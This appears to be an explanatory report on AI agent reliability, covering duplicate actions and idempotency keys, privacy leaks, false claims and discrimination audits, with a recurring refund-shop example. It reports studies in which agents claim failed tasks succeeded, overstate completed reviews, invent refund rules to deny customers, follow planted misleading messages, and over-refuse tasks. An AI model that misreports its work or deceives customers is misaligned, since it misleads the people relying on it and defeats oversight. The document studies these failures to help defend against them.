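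An idempotency key removes the need to know. Before the first attempt, the shop's software creates a label for this particular refund, such as "complaint-5512-refund", and saves it:

1. The agent's request goes out with the key attached.
2. The payment system finds no record of the key, so it pays $40 and stores the key with the result.
3. The network loses the confirmation.
4. The agent retries, and the software attaches the same key.
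5. The payment system finds the key, pays nothing and returns the stored result.

If the first request never arrived, the key is still unused and the retry pays the customer once. If the first request is slow, whichever copy arrives first makes the payment and the other has no effect.

The protection fails if the key changes. Suppose the model writes the keys itself and labels its second attempt "complaint-5512-refund-retry1". The payment system has no record of that key, so it pays again. Li found two cases in which an agent changed the key when resending a delayed request, for example by adding a similar suffix, and both produced a duplicate. None of the 432 resent requests that kept the original key produced one. The first attempt also needs a key. When it had none, 68% of the resent requests produced duplicates.

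Li therefore recommends that the surrounding software fix one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies. The inputs used to compute the key also matter. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a block of time. An immediate retry will usually get the same key, but a retry in the next block of time gets a new one, as does an email that the model has reworded.

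A key can also be too broad. If the shop based its keys only on the customer and the amount, a customer with two broken $40 kettles would get only one refund. Using a complaint number avoids this, provided each broken kettle has its own complaint.

### When checking first is enough

An agent without a key can still look up whether its first request went through before trying again. Li tested how well this works on tasks such as billing customers, sending emails and releasing software. The simulated services failed in twelve different ways, and software counted every action they carried out. (A repeated refund request was harmless in this simulation, so the payment duplicates were double charges.)

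The table shows the share of runs in which each model duplicated an action. It covers six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two weaker ones. Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once.

| What went wrong | Leading models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its confirmation was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted, but reported an error | 8% | 47% |
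| The request timed out and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The leading models handled lost confirmations well because they usually checked before retrying. Without the instruction, their duplicate rate on problems that a check could resolve rose only from 4% to 7%, while the rate for weaker models rose from 29% to 51%.

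Checking fails when the first request is delayed. The agent looks for the charge, finds nothing and sends another request, and then both take effect. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets a normal confirmation and has no reason to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests unless there is a known limit on the delay. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually resend a request that has vanished. Suppose it resends within ten minutes. If the request is eleven minutes late instead, the agent sees the same timeout and missing charge as if it had vanished, so it resends and the customer pays twice. An agent that waits an hour has the same problem with a request that is 61 minutes late.

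When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour led to exactly one action in only 84% of runs. In the same conditions, keys attached by the surrounding software led to exactly one action in 94% of runs, and the average task took a minute and a half.

Having a way to check could even lead to more duplicated actions. The leading models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions that they could look up but that had no protection against repeats, and only 13% of those they couldn't look up. Without a way to check, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs. When they could check, they usually trusted what they found, even if it was out of date.

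### Offering keys

At first, only the billing service and one social media platform in Li's simulation accepted keys. When Li made the other services accept them too and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents attached keys in 98% of runs. The table breaks this down by problem and adds a version in which software attached missing keys and checked before retrying.

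| What went wrong | Two services accept keys | All services accept keys | All accept keys, and software attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Error reported after the service acted | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Request arrived late | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Only half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

This is strong evidence for building keys into tools, because the models and tasks stayed the same. A shop choosing a payment service should ask whether the service accepts keys for refunds as well as charges.

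Li caused a fault in each of these runs, so the percentages don't predict how often a live agent will repeat an action. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 refunds a day and one in 1,000 loses its confirmation. At the weaker models' rate of 18%, the shop would pay one customer twice about every six days. At the leading models' 0.5%, that would happen about once every 200 days.

The shop couldn't rely on the agent to report the mistake. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task complete, and in most of those runs it listed nothing as uncertain. The shop would still need to compare payments with complaints every day.

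### Retries that the model never learns about

Software that sends an agent's requests over a network often resends failed ones automatically, without telling the model. When Li added up to three automatic retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever the confirmation of an unprotected action was lost, the software repeated the action before the model had a chance to check. Nearly all tasks still reached the required result, so a test that measured only completion would have missed the duplicates.

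Retries at two levels also multiply. If the software makes four attempts for every tool call and the agent makes the call four times, the payment system can receive 16 requests. The shop should turn off automatic retries for any action that has no key, and leave them on for harmless actions such as looking up an order.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put a check in that layer instead. After an unclear result, their software checks the company's records and retries only if the action hasn't happened. They tested it on two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. When faults were frequent, it cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% for account activation and from 76% to 20% for invoices.

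The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers told the agent in the other group to retry without checking and not to use keys. They also tested only one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with only 25 runs per setting. When Li added a similar check to stronger models, it made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, which already checked on their own. For a weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the share of runs without a duplicate or other failure rose slightly, from 59% to 62%.

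A safety check can also make a model less careful. Li tried a more elaborate version of the software that told the model it would verify an action before any retry. When requests arrived late, this reduced how often GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator from 12% of runs to 3%, and raised its duplicate rate from 50% to 71%. The software couldn't detect requests still on their way either, so its assurance was misleading. Li suggests that such software should attach keys silently, or tell the model only that the outcome is uncertain.

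### Loops, rate limits and spending caps

An idempotency key stops copies of one request, but an agent in a loop may make a new request each time. Suppose the refund agent emails a courier company for proof of damage, and the courier's agent replies asking for a photograph. The refund agent says the customer has already sent one and asks for the proof again. If they send one email between them every 30 seconds from 6 pm to 8 am, they will send 1,680 emails. Each has slightly different wording and its own key, so the mail system accepts them all.

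A step limit ends a task after a set number of tool calls. Li's basic setup allowed 40 calls, and Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allowed one retry for each operation. A limit per task wouldn't stop the exchange with the courier if every incoming email started a new task. The shop should also count messages per complaint and pass the complaint to a clerk after, say, five emails to the same address.

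A rate limit restricts how many requests a service accepts in a given period. The rejection message often includes how long to wait. It also makes clear that the service hasn't carried out the request, so retrying later is safe. In Li's tests, rate limits and other clear refusals led to duplicates in only 0.4% of runs. An agent or program that retries immediately can keep an overloaded service from recovering, so programmers often make each wait longer than the last, such as one second, then two, then four.

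A rate limit slows a loop without ending it. If the payment system accepts ten refunds an hour, an agent stuck in a loop can still make 140 refunds of $40 overnight and lose $5,600. A spending cap of $1,000 a day would stop the payments after 25 refunds. The payment system should enforce the cap across all the shop's agents, since two agents with separate caps could spend twice as much. The shop also needs a cap on what it pays for the model, because a loop that only reads records makes no payments but still adds to the computing bill.

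Once a loop has used up the day's $1,000, the next customer with a broken kettle gets nothing, even if her claim is good. The payment system should therefore alert a clerk well before spending reaches the cap, for example at $500, and send later claims to that clerk instead of rejecting them.

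## Experiments on disclosure and false claims

A payment system can cap how much money an agent sends, but no similar cap can stop the agent from revealing a stranger's address in an email or announcing a refund that was never issued. Whether a message leaks information or makes a false claim depends on who receives it and on facts outside the message, so researchers who test for these harms have to decide in advance who may know what and which statements are true.

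### Why the same address can be proper or improper to share

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. It holds that people share information in a particular setting, with expectations about where it will go next, and that a disclosure is improper when it breaks those expectations. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a doctor may properly receive but a bank's loan officer may not.

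*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes each flow of information by Nissenbaum's five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which someone may pass it on). Suppose Mr Park returns a faulty armchair, and the refund agent uses his address twice that day.

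| Element | Courier's label | Email to another customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The refund agent | The refund agent |
| Recipient | The courier | Ms Park, who has the same surname |
| Subject | Mr Park | Mr Park |
| Type | Home address | Home address |
| Terms | For deliveries and collections | For deliveries and collections |

The email differs from the label only in its recipient, but that is enough to make it improper. If the courier wanted the address for an advertising list, only the terms would differ from the label's, but sharing it would still be improper because Mr Park didn't give the shop his address for that purpose. A rule that treated all addresses alike would either block the label or allow the email.

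A message can also disclose a fact without stating it. In one of Staab and colleagues' simulations, an agenda mentioned "remediation actions" and departures from procedure, which revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. Software that searched outgoing messages for the word "audit" would have missed the disclosure.

### Leaks in ordinary tasks

PrivacyLens, a 2024 collection of tests, gives a model the record of an agent's work so far and asks it to take the last step, such as sending an email. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on the 493 PrivacyLens cases. Later tests have the agent do more of the work. Staab and colleagues built chains of four to eight tasks, during which new emails and notes keep arriving. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated workplace software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one of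 their tasks, a recruiter asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent includes details from a background check.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested agents in personal apps. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send Nora the remaining items as a status update. The agent sent all twelve, including the vet and dry-cleaner items, which the researchers had marked as private. The request was vague enough that a person might have read it the same way.

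The table gives the share of tasks in which each test found a leak.

| Test | Agents | Tasks | Leaks, best to worst agent | How the researchers chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | 493 | 27.2% to 43.2% | Took them from PrivacyLens |
| Staab and colleagues | 6 | 5,873 | 10.5% to 31.9% | Wrote everyday tasks and added traps |
| Goel and Gurevych | 15 | 117 | 13.7% to 98.3% | Favoured tasks on which stand-in models leaked |
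| Guo and colleagues | 12 | 936 | 32.5% to 94.4% | Kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked |

Like OpenAI's workplace test, these tests are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often one leaks information in daily use. They show that an agent's success at a task is no sign that it will avoid leaks. In Guo and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99% of tasks and leaked information in 94%. Staab and colleagues found that 86% to 92% of leaks happened in steps where the agent did what the user wanted. A shop that measured only how many complaints its agent resolved would miss such leaks.

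A low leak rate can also come from refusing tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 19% of Goel and Gurevych's tasks, but it refused 42% of them and leaked in 32% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of the tasks and refused under 2%.

Agents protect information that looks sensitive much better than information that is sensitive only in context. Averaged over Guo and colleagues' twelve agents, credit card details leaked 17% of the time and US social security numbers 29%, compared with 77% for booking details and 85% for personal preferences. A filter that searches for card numbers would therefore cover the information that agents already protect best. Leak rates also varied with the software around the model, as Claude Opus 5 leaked in 33% of tasks with Anthropic's Claude Code and 44% with OpenClaw.

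A single run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent will keep data private. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. The shop should run each of its privacy tests several times before trusting the result.

These leaks needed no attacker, but hostile text in the material an agent reads can cause more. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 41 business tasks in a simulated company. In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, the model tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience. In 266 runs, it followed text that the researchers had planted to mislead it, but only some of these runs involved disclosure because the count covers every kind of harm.

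### Judging a leak wrong and committing it anyway

Wang and colleagues compared how a model classified private information with how it handled that information during tasks. The model classified the information as sensitive 98% of the time, yet leaked it in 33% of cases, even when instructed to respect privacy. In the runs with leaks, its written reasoning usually dealt only with finishing the task, without mentioning privacy. So the model usually leaked information that it could recognise as private.

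The remedy was to make the judgement a required step. Before drafting a message, the model had to list every flow of information the message would create, describe each by the five elements, and write down whether it was appropriate and why. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3%, while its helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. Writing out the judgements contributed to the improvement. Without it, GPT-4o leaked in 11.4% of cases, and the rate for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 15.9% to 30.6%.

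The gap between judgement and action narrowed but did not close. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information in 36 cases. In 18 of them it had wrongly judged the flow acceptable, and in 11 others it had correctly judged the flow unacceptable but leaked the information anyway.

Newer models also need more than a general reminder. When Staab and colleagues added an instruction to protect privacy, the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more often, in 13.7% of steps instead of 10.5%. Goel and Gurevych had better results with a specific instruction, which told three models to name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person before writing. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks. The share of outputs that included everything the task required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%, perhaps because thinking about the recipient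 also shows what that person needs.

That gain matters because privacy and usefulness often conflict. *CI-Work* (2026) tested workplace agents and found that those that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. Instructing the refund agent to state who will receive each email and which details that person needs is probably better than instructing it to respect customers' privacy.

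Staab and colleagues went further and had models plan every information flow in advance, including what the recipient could infer from it. This cut the number of leaking steps by 53% to 80%, but GPT-5.4's average usefulness score fell from 0.92 to 0.77, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took almost four times as long. The planner could also ask the user when it was unsure, and GPT-5.4 did so in 89% of steps. At that rate, users would soon start approving requests without reading them.

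### Withholding data and labelling its flow

A check outside the agent doesn't rely on the agent to withhold private details, but it needs information about what the task requires. Goel and Gurevych tried a second model that removed private details from each draft before it went out. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of tasks, but the share of outputs that included everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the second model also removed details the recipient was supposed to get.

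Keeping data from the agent avoids this problem if the agent can't get the data elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) examines what happens when a website asks for a detail that is missing from the agent's authorised sources but available in another source it can reach. Suppose the shop hides addresses from its refund agent but lets it search old emails. If a courier's form requires an address, the agent may search the emails for one. The shop therefore has to block access to the inbox too, or have other software fill in the form.

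Information-flow labels, such as those on the calendar agent's data, can enforce the distinction between the courier and Ms Park. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reports very low leak rates for a design that tracks labels outside the model, where an attacker's text can't change them.

As with the calendar agent, strict tracking would also block harmless messages. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that dividing the work differently among several agents reduces this unnecessary blocking but can't eliminate it. A practical system therefore needs declassification, a controlled step that relaxes a label. At the shop, software could clear any message to a customer that contains only her own order number and the amount refunded.

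### False claims about the world

An agent can make false claims about the world, its operator's policy or its own work. The refund agent might tell a customer that her bank always shows refunds within an hour, that the shop takes returns for 90 days, or that it has just sent her $40. The shop needs outside information to check the claim about the bank, but it can check the other two against its own returns policy and payment records.

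Voting rules are a good subject for testing factual claims because they have official answers and a mistake can keep someone from voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study that the Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

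Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the study used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the web version and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

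This study tested answers rather than actions, and a reader could still check the deadline before relying on it. If an agent used the same wrong date to schedule a user's registration, the false claim would lead to harmful inaction, and the user might not see the date to check it.

The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports on a study by the company Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. In the voting study, 5.1% of answers to all questions had a clear factual error. The studies asked different questions, and Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots.

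### False claims about the operator's policy

An agent may misstate a policy because it never had the right document, as when the refund agent invents the 90-day returns period, or it may contradict a document it does have. The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* arose from an airline chatbot's false statement about refund rules.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for this in eight areas of customer service, including retail refunds. The model first receives the written rule and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it answers correctly, it then serves a simulated customer. It now also has a private business objective that favours the company, such as keeping refunds down, but no instruction to lie. In the paper's main example, a customer is entitled to a refund to her card,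 but the agent invents a rule about opened packages to deny it.

Some of the 18 models rarely made false claims under the business objective alone, while others made them in several areas. An explicit instruction to deny the entitlement substantially raised the rate of false claims for most models. In five of the eight areas, the most common method was to cite a false policy.

The preliminary question rules out ignorance as an explanation for these denials, so a better policy document wouldn't prevent them. A shop that tells its agent to minimise refunds may get false denials that nobody there asked for, so it should test the agent with that objective in place.

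### False claims about the agent's own work

To measure how often agents misreport their work, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the agents themselves. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), for instance, software determines the true state of a task before it reads the agent's progress report, so the report's wording can't influence the verdict.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' final messages with the state of the database across 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to her card, but the database has no record of the refund. Sadon and colleagues tested agents in a simulated company that blocked every change the agents attempted and usually returned an error saying that nothing had changed. The agents still often claimed to have made the change, for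 example by telling a clinic that they had updated a patient's record.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and recorded which files each model opened. A file counted as opened even if the model read only one line. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked reports from real programming sessions against the records of those sessions.

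| Test | Evidence compared with the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | Final state of the database | Agents claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed tasks (36%) |
| Sadon and colleagues | Attempted changes and company records | False claims about actions or records in 290 of 2,304 runs (13%) |
| Smyth and colleagues | Files the agent opened | 36% of reviews falsely claimed to be complete, and another 19% didn't mention the gap |
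| Yang and colleagues | Records of real sessions | 37% of 435 reports contained a false or unsupported claim |

The percentages measure different things. Advani's 36% is a share of failures, and the same 616 cases are 6% of all tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports. Yang and colleagues sampled real sessions at random, so their figure is the best guide to everyday programming, but it includes claims that went beyond the evidence and may have been true.

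Most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified exaggerated real work instead of inventing it. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 instead of 10. Another passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". The tests had passed, but they didn't check whether the changes had arrived.

False reports do harm because people stop checking the work. In Smyth and colleagues' test, reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for reviews that opened every file. Reviews that agents admitted were incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check. When users in Yang and colleagues' sessions challenged a false report, resolving it took another 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes on average, not counting the false reports nobody noticed.

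More capable models don't reliably solve this. Smyth and colleagues found that within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models that left files unread were about as likely to mislead as weaker ones that did. In Advani's data, the share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

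### Controls on statements

The shop can require its agent to answer policy questions only from approved documents and to pass a question to a clerk when no passage covers it. That should stop most invented returns periods, but it won't stop an agent that has the right rule and denies it. A citation isn't enough either, because Forum AI found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were among the most likely to contain buried errors. The shop's software should therefore copy the relevant passage from the document and show it to the customer beside the agent's answer.

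The shop also has to decide which source the agent should trust when two disagree. Sadon and colleagues planted Slack messages saying that a customer's support ticket had been reopened, while the ticketing system listed it as solved. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, although the user had encouraged the mistake by telling them to check Slack for updates. The refund agent should take a payment's status from the payment system, even if a colleague or customer has written something different.

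Software should check an agent's claims about its own work against the state of the system, without relying on the agent's report. Before a message about a refund goes out, the shop's software can look for a payment with the same order number, customer and amount. All three have to match, because a $40 refund to Mr Park doesn't mean Ms Park has received hers.

Asking a second model whether a conversation went well is an unreliable way to catch false reports of success. Advani tested five models as judges and found that they treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. If staff had reviewed the 10% of conversations that the best judge rated most suspicious, they would have caught 13% of the false reports. With a simple program trained on word patterns, they would have caught 72%, though half of its alarms would have been false, and it did much worse in a type of business it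 had not been trained on.

A model is better at detecting false claims when it has the agent's records and instructions on what to compare. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check each claim in a report against the agent's earlier work, with guidance on the common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. With the same records but only a one-line request to find such claims, it caught 60%. The shop could use a checker like this for claims that payment records can't verify, such as the agent's claim that it read a customer's earlier complaints.

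Customers can do some of the checking too. False reports of success made up nearly half of failures in Advani's airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. Telecoms is only one type of business and may differ from the other two in other ways. Still, a page showing customers their refunds directly from the payment records would be cheap to build.

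When a false statement gets past these checks, the shop should send a correction. If one customer complains about the 90-day returns period, staff need to search the log for everyone else who received the same promise. The correction should include the false statement, the real policy and the customer's options. It also has to arrive while people can still act on it. A voter, for example, needs the correct registration deadline before it passes.

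A correction can't undo what a customer has already done because of a false claim. If she kept an unwanted kettle for 60 days because the agent promised her 90, she may learn the real limit too late to return it. The shop can still honour the promise or compensate her. It can do less for Mr Park, because even if Ms Park agrees to delete the email with his address, the shop can't make her forget it or confirm that she kept no copy. He could replace a leaked card number in a few days, but moving home would take much longer.

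## Audit studies of discrimination

A single case rarely contains enough evidence to show discrimination, so researchers compare cases. In a paired audit, they submit pairs of cases that are alike except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare the outcomes across many pairs.

### How a paired audit works

To audit the refund agent, the shop could send it the same complaint about a cracked kettle twice, signed once by Emily Baker and once by Lakisha Washington. The photograph, price and order history would stay the same. The shop would repeat this with other complaints and names, since a single name can also suggest age or social class.

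Audit studies are older than language models. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) explains that enforcement of US housing law has long relied on pairs of testers with similar needs and backgrounds. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively White names 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names.

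In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They matched about 6,000 real job adverts with invented candidates and asked each model whether to offer a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, treated both candidates alike in 94% of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. If names had no effect, chance would almost never split those 1,396 pairs this unevenly.

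An audit of 100 pairs would have missed this gap. At the same rates, it would have produced about six disagreements, four in one direction and two in the other, and a split that small could easily be random. The shop would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

The paired cases also have to be alike. In one part of the audit in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), Black-named candidates scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, mostly because their names were on weaker applications. The gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared identical applications.

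### The four-fifths ratio

Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so an employer checking its own decisions usually compares selection rates. Suppose an agent shortlists 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another. The ratio of the two rates is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so the employer should investigate.

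A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, partly because small samples vary by chance. If the agent picked 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio would be 0.67, but a gap at least that large would arise about half the time if every applicant had a 50% chance of being picked. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap of at least 18 points only about 1% of the time. Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, the groups may differ in something the job requires, such as a driving licence. The employer would have to check whether the groups do differ in this way and whether the job really has that requirement.

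A high ratio does not prove fairness either. Suppose the refund agent approves 98% of claims from one group and 90% of equally valid claims from another. The ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold, but the agent refuses the second group five times as often. When the agent approves most claims, the shop should compare refusal rates as well as approval rates.

The rule's official status is now in doubt. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law, because they treat unequal effects as more than a way to uncover intentional discrimination. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed withdrawing the guidelines, but that experts advise employers to keep testing. Daily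 Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that legal liability for unequal effects would remain even without the guidelines. Private claims over AI screening, such as *Mobley v. Workday*, also continue. The ratio remains a quick way to find decisions that need a closer look, whatever happens to the rule.

### Neutral rules and proxies

An agent that gives Emily a refund for a kettle but refuses Lakisha a refund for the same kettle is treating them differently, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. They say a neutral rule with unequal effects, such as rejecting every complaint in clumsy English, has a disparate impact. Some such rules are justified. For example, an order number may be harder for some groups to provide, but the shop needs it to find the order.

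A paired audit that changes only names won't detect the language rule, because the agent will refuse both versions of a badly written complaint. The shop would have to vary the writing too, or compare the outcomes of real customers.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem either, because other details can act as proxies for group membership. Suppose the agent asks for extra proof from customers in one postcode, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Members of that minority are then asked for it far more often than other customers, even though the agent has no data on anyone's ethnicity.

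Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of an alumni group to anonymised résumés, either from a historically Black college or from a mostly White university of similar standing. Some models then favoured one set of candidates over the other. Ordinary prose can also hint at demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models inferred it from résumés without identifying details.

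Pricing has the same problem. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests agents that set a price for each customer based on past product choices, without demographic data. Groups of customers with similar tastes may still overlap with protected groups, so the paper recommends monitoring prices across protected groups.

A buyer could also use an agent that withholds her location, purchase history and identity. *Private Again* (2026) argues that this would deprive sellers of the data they need to set discriminatory prices. But a shop that delivers goods eventually needs the buyer's address, and a seller without data on its customers can't check whether its prices treat groups equally.

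### Which groups models favour

The audits differ on which groups the models disadvantage. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) favoured White and male candidates, while the later models showed either no clear gap or one in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage-point gap in interview offers for five of the models.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favouring White names | 1.92, favouring men |
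| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favouring Black names | 0.18, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Only one model in the study dates from 2023, so the apparent reversal between generations rests on a single example. The gaps by race are also small. The largest, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, would fail the four-fifths test only if the model accepted fewer than about 15% of candidates.

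Vohra and Ravikiran found no dependable gap between groups in five newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, asking the models to rate people, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four people at a time. They had planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two would look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, and none met it. Being listed first raised a person about a tenth of a place in the rankings, at least as much as any name did. The data rule out anything larger than a very small penalty in hiring rankings, but are less conclusive for rankings of borrowers and patients.

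Random variation can also look like bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, scored the same profiles under names from six groups, defined by race and sex. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same request. The spread was 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the spread was noise. After correcting the method, they examined 7,909 decisions across all three fields and found a small effect in some hiring tests, with white men's names scoring lowest.

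Other systems favour White candidates. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found that some systems put Black men in particular at a disadvantage. The study used embedding models, which turn each résumé and job description into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match the job. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) ran three such models on White and Black candidates with comparable work histories, and White candidates took about 83% of the top places. These résumés also listed student and ethnic organisations, which signal race more strongly than a name alone.

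Adding context to a prompt can also increase or reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in simple hiring tests. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the models had explicit instructions not to discriminate. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), by contrast, recommended mortgage rates differed by race in 51% of cases with a bare prompt, and less often when the prompt included more of the applicant's financial details.

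The largest gap is between English and non-English names. *MortarBench* (2026) tested seven models as assistants to mortgage lenders. The researchers added a deposit to a bank statement, changed only the sender's name and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. For names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, the figure was 92.4%. A name in another script may be weak evidence of a foreign sender, but the statement described each deposit as a transfer through ACH, a US payment network, and gave no country. A borrower whose relatives have such names could face extra questions about ordinary gifts.

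Because these results vary so much, the shop can't infer from an audit of another system whether its own agent is fair or whom it disadvantages. Most of these audits also record one answer to one prompt. Morla and colleagues let models ask for more information but never supplied any. The refund agent has more ways to discriminate because it decides which records to open and how long to search. IBM's *Discriminatory actions risk for AI* lists the choice of sources as one way bias can enter an agent's work.

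### Stated views and actual choices

Asking a model whether it treats groups equally is a poor test of how it acts. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) compared six models' direct answers with their decisions in simulations. In one direct test, they told a model that someone had left home before a possible flood and asked for the person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as an option. In the matching simulation, the model invented 100 characters of each gender and decided whether each would leave. More advanced models showed less bias in their direct answers but more in their simulated decisions.

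These results show that a model can pass a direct test and still rely on group stereotypes when it acts. Predicting whether a woman would leave her home is different from deciding how to treat her, so the results don't establish that an agent would refuse women refunds.

A model's explanation of a decision may not reveal what influenced it. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased hiring decisions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a bias unrelated to race or sex. They asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled as coming from several. The agents gave higher marks to answers labeled with the names of more capable models, and mostly didn't disclose that the labels had influenced them. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

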